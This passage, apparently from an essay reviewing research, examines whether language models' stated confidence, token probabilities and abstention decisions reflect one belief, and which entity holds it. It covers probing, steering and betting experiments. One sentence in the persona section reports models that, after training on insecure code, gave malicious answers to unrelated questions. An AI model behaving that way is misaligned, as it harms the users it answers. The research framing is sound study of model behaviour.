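Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or drop conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment. Testing for each requires a different experiment.

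| Information | Experiment that bears on it | What the experiment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contained in the model | Train a probe on the activations | Whether the model does anything with the information |
| Used in keeping or dropping conclusions | Change the activations and see whether the model keeps, changes or withholds its answer | Whether the model can report the information |
| Available to self-assessment | Change the activations and see whether the model rates its answer differently | Whether the rating is a judgement about justification |

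Agolli gives examples of each, including the error-detecting probes and contradicted models mentioned earlier. One of the probes, from Orgad and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The contradicted models readily dropped answers below a certain token probability but abruptly became resistant to changing answers above it. Lindsey (2025) tested availability by inserting the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model about its own state. The best models tested succeeded only about 20% of the time.

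### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) first examined the internals of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They used two prompts. The first asked a model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. The second asked it to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it. They trained one probe on activations from the first prompt to predict how often the model got each problem right in 50 attempts, and another on activations from the second prompt to predict the confidence the model stated. On new problems, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

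A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activations, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which they calculate by multiplying the matching entries, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.

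In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. We'd expect this from unrelated directions, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

But directions at right angles can still carry related signals. The height and weight axes of a chart are at right angles, but taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and checked how well they could still predict stated confidence. A new probe had 96–99% of the original's explanatory power. Removing the directions for stated confidence left 72–96% of the explanatory power for accuracy, so the overlap wasn't trivial at some layers. The variation that the two signals shared was always less than 9% of the total that either probe explained.

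The relation between the signals changed when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in response to the same prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar used a simpler kind of direction, subtracting the average activation for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases. They computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model did both tasks, meaning that the direction for high stated confidence pointed away from the direction for problems the model could solve.

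Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. That explanation is doubtful because their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Something about being given both tasks at once may have caused the reversal instead. Loss of information alone can't easily explain it, because that would only weaken the relation between the signals.

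Miao and Ungar also built a system that reads the accuracy signal and steers the stated confidence to match:

1. A probe estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem, before the model starts its answer.
2. The system looks up how strongly it must steer the model, on average, to produce a stated confidence equal to that estimate.
3. The model rates its confidence in a separate run while the system steers it by that amount.

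On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is a "readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

The results support only part of this conclusion. Steering did control the rating. In Mistral, it moved the average stated confidence on the mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. But the system would also have worked if the estimate in step 1 had come from a table of how hard each problem was. Its success shows that the activations contain a good estimate of accuracy, but does not show that the model ever uses that estimate.

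In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tried to test directly whether a model uses its internal confidence signal. They trained probes that predicted with about 70–75% accuracy whether a model would solve a problem, and called the signal a "solvability belief". They then added the probe's direction to the activations on problems the model was likely to fail. On hard mathematics problems, this raised the probe's estimate of success from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model still solved only 8.4% of them.

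Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief plays no part in solving problems, but adding a probe's direction will raise the probe's output whether or not the belief has changed. Even a real change of belief might not help the model solve problems. Convincing a student that she can solve an equation doesn't give her the solution, though it might make her less likely to skip the question. To find out whether a model uses its confidence, researchers need a task where confidence should affect what the model does.

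### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a two-stage task. In the first stage, a model answered a question. It then saw its answer in a separate prompt and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either on a scale of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would send "I don't know" instead. The first stage did not mention this choice.

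Kumaran tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, each on the same two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. The internal signal was the token probability of the chosen option, which Kumaran calibrated on other questions.

A good estimate of correctness should predict abstention mainly because models abstain more often when they are wrong. To see whether a signal did more than this, Kumaran calculated a decision-truth gap:

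gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer or withhold it better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For example, a model's stated confidence might be higher for a random committed answer than for a random withheld one 70% of the time, but higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one only 57% of the time. The gap is 0.70 − 0.57 = 0.13, which was also the median gap for the ten labels. The median gap was 0.20 for numbers, leaving out one combination in which the model answered "100" almost every time, and only 0.018 for calibrated token probability.

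The standard prompt for the second stage may have encouraged abstention, because it warned that some questions had no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gaps hardly changed.

### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran considers two explanations. In the first, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the model's evidence that its answer is correct, and the model abstains when this reading falls below a threshold. In the second, stated confidence also includes a separate component that concerns commitment and is unrelated to correctness. Under both explanations, stated confidence should predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its rating is below 50%, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, even if many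 answers rated above 50% are wrong.

To choose between the two explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For example, if answers with a token probability of 0.8 usually get a rating of 70%, and one of them gets 50%, its leftover is −20 points. Kumaran reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, the leftover would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also had a commitment component, the leftover should predict abstention but not correctness.

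| Median AUROC after removing the overlap | Abstention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover stated confidence (ten labels) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Leftover token probability | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The leftover stated confidence predicted abstention in all eight combinations but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component for commitment.

The test is less decisive than this suggests, because noise can also predict abstention. Suppose a model's evidence supports two answers equally, at 0.6, but errors in its self-rating lead it to rate them 0.4 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the model withholds the first answer and commits to the second. The errors are unrelated to which answer is right, yet they determine whether the model answers. The noisy-reading explanation, as Kumaran states it, therefore predicts the same pattern as the commitment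 component.

The result does count against noise that arises only when the model writes its rating. The model gave its rating and made its decision in response to separate prompts, so a slip in choosing the label "Likely" wouldn't have carried over to the decision. Something that token probability doesn't capture must have influenced both. It could be a readiness to commit or a poor second estimate of correctness that the model uses for both tasks. Similarly, a student who wrongly believes she is weak at geometry might rate herself low in it and skip the geometry questions.

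The similarity between the rating and decision tasks may also matter. Both required the model to assess an existing answer, while the token probability came from choosing the answer. This fits the fragmentation view, on which the model might use one body of information to produce answers and another to assess them.

But the division was only partial. Leftover token probability predicted abstention about as well as leftover stated confidence did. When Kumaran used all the signals together to predict abstention, a median of 45% of what they explained was common to more than one signal. In the access table for the Astana model, a credence of 0.60 guided both the rating and the bet, and the 0.95 influenced neither. Kumaran's models, by contrast, seem to have used both signals when deciding whether to abstain.

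The gap also appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer. Across four question sets of varying difficulty, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probability was available for seven combinations, and its gap was again close to zero. But written reasoning had made token probability a poor measure of the evidence, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven. Removing the overlap with token probability is therefore a weaker test for these models.

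Stated confidence can also predict a model's decisions without guiding them well. Agolli cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties for errors made abstaining the best choice. This is compatible with stated confidence predicting abstention if models abstain more readily on answers they rate low but don't sensibly adjust their threshold for abstaining to the size of the penalty.

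### Changing the decision from inside

Kumaran also examined the activations of two of these models at the position right after the answer. In Gemma 4, a probe at this position predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, although the choice had not yet been presented. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. Gemma 3 gave similar results (AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.64, and a cosine of −0.025).

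The probe for abstention also did much better than all the confidence measures combined, whose AUROC was about 0.12 lower in Gemma 4 and 0.30 lower in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, the activations fell into two clusters along the probe's direction, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the questions, almost the same as the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. This split looks more like a partly made decision than a credence, which could take any value between 0 and 1.

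To test whether stated confidence and token probability have separate effects, Kumaran built a steering direction for each by subtracting the average activation for low values from the average for high values. In the relevant layers of Gemma 4, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran then removed from each direction its component along the other and steered with what remained. Steering towards low stated confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering with the direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

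This is better evidence for two signals with separate effects than a probe alone can give, because each direction changed the decision after Kumaran removed its overlap with the other. But the evidence comes from one model. Kumaran didn't run the test on Gemma 3, where the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80. With so much overlap, what remained of each direction would have been hard to interpret.

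These cosines also limit what we can conclude from Miao and Ungar's results, because a model can be bad at tracking its own accuracy without having two separate confidence signals. Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with accuracy, rather than with token probability, and found a near-zero cosine. Kumaran likewise found nearly unrelated directions for abstention and correctness, but the directions for the two confidence signals overlapped moderately in one model and heavily in the other.

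Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in an earlier steering experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with abstention as a fifth option. Its abstention rate was 66.5% when steered to the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. They built the steering direction by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where that preference was weaker. The direction therefore probably included a preference for or against abstaining, so some of the effect was to be expected. They also found that stated confidence and token probability each helped to predict abstention in all four models they tested, and that the two signals had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

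### Where stated confidence comes from

If a model has one credence and reports it badly, we might expect the report to start from the state that produced the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces where stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on open trivia questions. The researchers tested whether the model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or works it out earlier and stores it.

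The experiments focused on the line break immediately after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at this point can't depend on a later request for a confidence rating. Steering these activations still changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the position just before the rating had its strongest effect in layers 30–35. This order suggests that the model forms an assessment after the answer and retrieves it later.

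The researchers checked that the line break didn't merely store the answer. They copied its activations from a question with a low confidence rating into the model's processing of a question with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two questions with similar ratings had much less effect.

They also stopped the final position from drawing directly on the question and answer, which changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control test did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings with a short rating prompt. It made no clear difference with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information had also spread to the words in between. The researchers regard retrieval from storage as the model's main method, but not its only one.

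The stored assessment contained more than token probability. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability together explained 10%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, had no detectable effect on stated confidence.

For the Astana model, this would mean that the 0.95 comes from the step that chooses "Astana" and the 60% from a later step that assesses it. The two steps need not involve two lasting credences, since a person can also blurt out an answer, think about it, and become less sure. If the model had revised its credence in this way, the lower credence should also affect what it does next. Researchers could test this by asking it to name the capital again in the same conversation. If the probability of "Astana" fell towards 0.60, a single revised credence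 would explain both figures. If it stayed at 0.95, fragmentation would be more plausible, though Agolli notes that models also become more confident in an answer when the conversation shows that they gave it earlier. The test would need to hide the first answer or correct for this effect.

### A shared state before the answer

Other evidence suggests that the signals have a common source. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma 3's activations at one position, just before it chose an option. These activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in calibrated token probability. With the activations already included, adding either confidence measure hardly improved the prediction of the other.

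The activations predicted each signal largely independently of the other. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in stated confidence than token probability did, and 45 points more of the variation in token probability than stated confidence did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both signals are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the activations before an answer have no effect on stated confidence, but the experiments used different questions and tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the model had already seen the possible answers. On the open trivia questions, activations before the answer explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence. The probes showed that the activations contain information about the later rating, while the interventions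 on trivia questions showed that the model doesn't mainly use those activations to produce it. No one has yet reported the same interventions on the rating for the multiple-choice questions, so it remains uncertain whether both signals derive from that state.

Even if the two signals share a state inside the model, that state isn't necessarily a single credence. A patient's temperature and blood pressure are still two measurements when a doctor records them in the same file. Similarly, a state before the answer could still supply two credences if it contains two quantities that vary largely independently and later affect behaviour in different ways.

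### How separate the signals are

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a model has one credence and only loses information when reporting it. Stated confidence has a component that token probability doesn't capture. This component also affects whether the model commits to an answer, and it is a poor predictor of correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along the direction specific to stated confidence changed whether the model committed. In Gemma 3, the model's confidence rating came mainly from an assessment it had formed after answering.

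The evidence is also against fully separate stores. The signals share much of their power to predict abstention, both influence whether the model commits to an answer, and the same activations carry information about both before the model answers. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton are a better comparison, because his fragments overlapped. But Lewis used different fragments for different purposes, and researchers haven't yet found a task on which a model uses one confidence signal but not the other.

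A defender of the single-belief account could also say that the extra component is caution rather than a second credence. A model trained to be careful with obscure subjects might rate its answers lower and withhold more of them, even when its credence in them is high. This would explain why the component predicts abstention but not correctness. Kumaran's task can't rule out this explanation, because caution and low credence both lead to abstention.

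The bet and the lookup from the Astana example could separate the two. A cautious model should decline the bet and pay to look the capital up. If it declined the bet but answered without the lookup, neither caution nor a single credence would explain both choices.

None of these experiments shows akrasia. The models rated how likely an answer was to be correct, but they didn't have to say whether their evidence justified believing it. When a model abstains, it withholds the answer, so the experiment can't detect whether it still holds a belief against its own judgement. The closest match to Agolli's imaginary software agent is Kumaran's finding that token probability predicted both correctness and commitment even after its overlap with stated confidence was removed. The decision to commit may therefore draw on useful information that the model's stated confidence leaves out.

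## Whether both signals belong to one believer

Akrasia requires one subject to hold both a belief and the judgement against it. Fragmentation also requires a single mind, because the fragments must be parts of the same mind. But two partly separate confidence signals could belong to one divided believer or to two believers with different opinions. So it matters what "the model" refers to in a sentence like "The model believes that the capital is Astana."

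Philosophers call the question of what counts as one mind the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, separate two parts of it. First, it isn't obvious whether one model running on many computers for many users at once amounts to one mind or thousands. Second, it isn't obvious that a mind, if there is one, lasts through a whole conversation. The problem arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, because they must still decide what to attribute those beliefs to.

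### The trained weights

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions. If the believer is the weights, both signals belong to it, because the same weights produced the 0.95 and the 60%. But those weights could also produce a conspiracy theorist's speech about how Kazakhstan doesn't exist, so treating everything they can produce as the believer's beliefs would mean that it believes almost anything.

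In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers thinks we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and that these quasi-agents are not the model itself. The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether the beliefs are real. Beckmann and Butlin report three of his reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one character.

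Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Beckmann and Butlin describe Goldstein and Lederman as looking for entities whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires can predict, without dividing the system too finely. No such set predicts everything the weights can produce, but the model is easier to predict within one conversation, where it mostly tries to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals the prompt gives it.

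If interpretationism is right, the 0.95 has no special status as a measure of what the Astana model believes. It matters only as far as it helps predict what the model does.

One internal confidence signal, sample agreement, seems to belong to the weights. If each run of a model is its own believer, nine answers of "Astana" and one of "Almaty" come from ten different believers. The count is still informative about any one of them, because all ten runs are in the same state until they choose different tokens.

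### One running instance

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to treat the believer as the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. They prefer this to treating a particular computer as the believer because a service can process successive parts of one conversation on servers in different cities, and one server can handle many conversations at once.

Jonathan Birch objects that even a virtual instance is not a lasting mind. A model makes a separate pass through its weights for every token, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next, which he considers too little. If he is right, one short-lived process gave "Astana" a probability of 0.95 and another wrote "60%", and no subject had both attitudes.

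Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's forward passes share much more than the transcript. At each token, the model stores vectors called keys, which work like an index, and values, which hold information. Later passes search the keys and retrieve the matching values. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 key-value pairs (8 key-value heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens).

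What the connections carry is better evidence than their number, which proves little by itself because two computers on a network also exchange a lot of data. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model started the line and then influenced its choice of words. Something similar seems to happen with confidence. An earlier experiment showed that Gemma 3 forms an assessment just after its answer and retrieves it when it writes its rating. So if the Astana model gives its answer and its rating in one reply, there is a good case that a single instance has both signals.

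Some services switch models partway through a conversation. Suppose one model answers "Astana" and another rates confidence in that answer. The second model can't use the first one's keys and values, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. Chalmers prefers to identify the believer with the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. On that view, the answer and the rating still belong to one subject.

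When one model gives an answer and a second model states a confidence in it, Beckmann and Butlin count two minds. That seems the better description of a confidence mismatch, because the second model's "60%" is its assessment of another model's answer. By contrast, when the same model moves to another server, it recreates almost exactly the same internal states by reprocessing the transcript.

The instance view also limits what we can learn from many confidence experiments. Miao and Ungar collected solutions and ratings with separate prompts, and Kumaran's models also rated their answers in a separate prompt. If each conversation has its own believer, these experiments compare different believers that share the same weights, so they can't show one believer going against its own judgement.

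### A persona

The remaining candidate is a persona, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The most familiar is the helpful assistant that developers train models to be, but models can have others. For example, when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers could strengthen or weaken this behaviour by steering the models' activations along certain directions.

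Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways for a persona to be a mind. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms that produce the persona's behaviour in every conversation. On this second view, an assistant that was sure of Astana in one conversation and doubted it in another would be one mind with conflicting beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

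| Candidate | Answer and rating in one reply | Answer and rating in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Same subject | Same subject |
| Thread | Same subject, even if the service switches models | Different subjects |
| Virtual instance | Same subject, unless the service switches models | Different subjects |
| Persona within one conversation | Same subject, unless the persona changes | Different subjects |
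| Persona across conversations | Same subject, unless the persona changes | Same subject, if the same persona is active in both |

It may also be that only the hedge belongs to the persona. A novelist can know who the murderer is while writing a detective who doesn't. Similarly, the assistant might be a modest character who doubts that the capital is Astana, while the internal confidence of 0.95 belongs to whatever produces the character. The mismatch would then not be akratic, because the two signals would not belong to the same believer.

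Whether this is plausible depends on how deeply a persona changes a model's internal representations. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction representing whether a claim is true depends on the active persona. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. Training on harmful examples changed those representations more broadly. Telling a model to play a nervous librarian may therefore leave its representation of the facts about Kazakhstan intact. The trained assistant is a deeper persona, so the 0.95 is more likely to be the assistant's own.

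None of these studies measured confidence. Researchers could test the idea by steering the Astana model away from the assistant persona and asking the same question. If the hedge disappeared but the internal confidence stayed at 0.95, the hedge would probably belong to the persona and the confidence to something more general.

A persona seems to survive gaps in its activity because the model draws on its own past activations, so being intermittent may not prevent it from having beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin found that the model they tested, Qwen3 32B, didn't keep its persona active while it processed the user's words. They then edited the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words in a conversation where it had come to describe itself as conscious. It had answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, but after the edit it called itself a "language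 model" every time.

Birch calls the character in a conversation an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that such characters may have beliefs and persist over time. But a persona might be more like a personality than a mind. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet most people think he was still the same person. A new persona can also still access what the model processed under the old one, which Beckmann and Butlin admit is a point in favour of the virtual instance.

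For confidence mismatches, the virtual instance looks like the best candidate for the believer, because a judgement can correct a belief only if the two are connected, as they are within an instance. But Wilder, a computer scientist, asks in an online essay whether a model whose personas behave very differently is a platform for several agents or a single agent behind all the personas. If it is a single agent, some of the inconsistencies in its output may mean that its beliefs are incoherent or that it has no beliefs.

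### The comparison with a book

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, doubts that we should expect language models to be coherent. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he imagines a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, and says it would be silly to ask what the book really thinks.

The comparison draws on Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, in which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

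Instead, some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others responded when they didn't. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a representation of "yellow" in these heads' input and adding one of "red", which flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that it calculated the sum first. People do something similar when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 at a glance.

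This suggests that the Astana model may use different mechanisms to name a capital and to check a named capital. But Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and it doesn't show that the mechanisms are unconnected, although The Decoder's article claims they are. The heads that checked the colour relied on representations of bananas, and the model they studied might use the same representations to recall the colour.

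Batson's comparison to a book suits the trained weights better than a running instance. The training text comes from many authors who disagree with each other, as the pages of the book do. But a model writing its confidence rating can retrieve information from the point where it gave its answer, and the pages of a book have no such connection. Whether the model uses that information well has to be judged from its behaviour.

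### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models act on their confidence. The models, all now old, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first experiment, the models gave their confidence in answers to forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, then bet up to $100 at the market's odds. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%. A bet on "Yes" costs 75 cents for every dollar it could pay out, but the model should expect only 60 cents back, so it should bet on "No". No model chose the side that fit its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the other side.

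The models may have made the wrong bets because they bet on whatever they thought likely and ignored the price. Most of them had passed a practice round in which they bet on a fair coin at uneven odds, but neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so that round couldn't reveal this mistake. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models revised their forecasts when they saw the market's odds. A partial revision also can't explain the wrong bets, because a model that moved from 60% to 70% should still bet on "No".

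Something stable was guiding the models' bets, even if it wasn't the confidence they had stated. Pal and colleagues ran the experiment twice, asking the models to maximise their expected winnings in one version and the logarithm of their money, which rewards smaller bets, in the other. The sides the models chose in the two versions had a correlation of around 0.9.

In the second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's confidence and how often it answered without searching. A model that consistently searched more when it was less confident would score 1. The correlations were mostly positive but only moderate, and they were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probability.

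In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. The models did this moderately well, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did it best. The experiment measured confidence by token probability and sample agreement, so it doesn't test whether models act on their stated confidence.

Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, compared with 0.51 with accuracy. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still not act in line with its confidence.

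### Information missing from the stated probability

Betting mistakes make these results hard to interpret, because a model might have a clear belief but use it badly. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making few assumptions about a model's preferences. They gave four models patient descriptions and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

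If a model's stated probability is its full belief, then once we know that probability, knowing whether a patient is actually ill shouldn't help us predict the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the model used information in its decisions that its stated probability didn't reflect.

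Yamin and colleagues found signs of missing information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was often small. Adding the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by 0% to 23%. The two measures didn't always agree. For Llama's judgements about crying infants, one showed the largest violation in the study, while the other showed an improvement of only 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

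Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability made a diagnosis more likely. It nearly always did when the model could only diagnose the disease or rule it out, but there were more exceptions when it could also defer. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had no significant exceptions. They conclude that stated probabilities aren't fully consistent with rational decisions but are often close.

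### One number behind sixteen answers

A stated probability might also be an imperfect measurement of a belief that guides everything the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single hidden number for each case, *z*, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case.

They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

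- a patient who may have chronic kidney disease
- a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, who may be the werewolf
- a social science experiment that may have a higher average outcome in one condition than in the other

For each case, the models answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. In three, they estimated how likely the claim was, using a number, a range or a phrase such as "Somewhat likely". In the other 13, they made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts specified a probability threshold, a bet or the relative severity of two kinds of mistake. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third.

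The statistical model treats the stated probability as a noisy reading of *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, it uses this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) means ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), which turns a probability into a number that can be positive or negative. Each prompt has its own α and β, which together set the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The value of β also sets how sharply the probability of a "yes" changes around that point. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely.

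In the earlier bet on Astana, a model should accept if its confidence is above two thirds. If β is 2, the formula puts the switching point there when α is −1.39. The model would then accept 36% of the time with a *z* of 0.60 and 99% of the time with a *z* of 0.95.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated *z* from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers.

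Less capable models scored much lower. They also tended to need a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, which suggests that some of the inconsistency Pal and colleagues found was due to the models' age.

If separate beliefs guided different answers, adding a second hidden number should improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder added one for all nine models and all three kinds of case, and the predictions were nearly identical. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's words and choices express one belief.

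### Which entity holds the belief

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether that belief belongs to the weights or to an instance. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times to get a probability, which gave 25 estimates per case.

Shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case. One line of reasoning might make a player look guilty and another might clear them, and the later estimates would reflect the reasoning they came after. If the belief belonged entirely to the weights, the estimates should have varied as much within one line of reasoning as between different ones.

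In a second version, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped predict answers from another, so instances with the same weights seem to share many beliefs. But answers from the same line of reasoning were usually better predictors, sometimes by a lot. Attributing beliefs to the weights would miss these differences, so the result better supports attributing them to the virtual instance. The experiment didn't vary personas, so it doesn't test whether the beliefs belong to them.

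### Outputs compared with outputs

These results don't necessarily conflict with the evidence for separate confidence signals inside a model, because Smolin and Wilder compared a model's outputs only with its other outputs. Their analysis didn't include an internal figure like the 0.95, so that figure could have differed from *z* in every case without affecting the results.

Their findings even fit Kumaran's decision-truth gap. If stated confidence and the decision to commit both express *z*, and token probability measures something else, stated confidence should predict commitment better than token probability.

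All 16 prompts asked the models to assess a supplied claim rather than produce an answer like "Astana". If models use one body of information to answer and another to assess, as Kumaran's results suggest they might, these prompts tested only the one used to assess. Every prompt also asked the model to reason in writing first, so a model could have worked out a probability there and then applied the prompt's rule to it. Its answers would then have been consistent whatever its internal signals were.

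The formula also allows a consistent mismatch. Suppose a model always acts with more confidence than it states, betting as if it were 95% confident when it states 60%, and 80% confident when it states 40%. Its stated confidence and its bets would still rise and fall together, and the fitted α and β would account for the difference. A good fit therefore shows that a model ranks cases in a consistent order, but not that it assigns them the same probability for every purpose.

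Both signals could reflect one hidden number, *z*, without belonging to one believer. Two doctors who read the same patient's file will often agree, so one doctor's estimates would help predict the other's decisions. Smolin and Wilder could check for this by estimating *z* from one language model's answers and using it to predict another's. If that worked as well as it does within a single model, *z* would mostly reflect how strong the evidence is in each case.

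### An experiment that combines both

To settle the matter, researchers need to measure outputs and internal signals together, in one instance. They could do it with a capable model whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a factual question and let it answer without written reasoning. Record the token probability of the answer and the activations just after it.
2. Copy the conversation at that point and give each copy a different task, such as rating the answer, betting on it, deciding whether to look it up or planning a delivery. Every copy then starts from the same internal state.
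3. Estimate *z* from some of the tasks and predict the others. Then add the internal signals and check whether the predictions improve.
4. Steer each signal separately, as Kumaran did, and see which tasks change.

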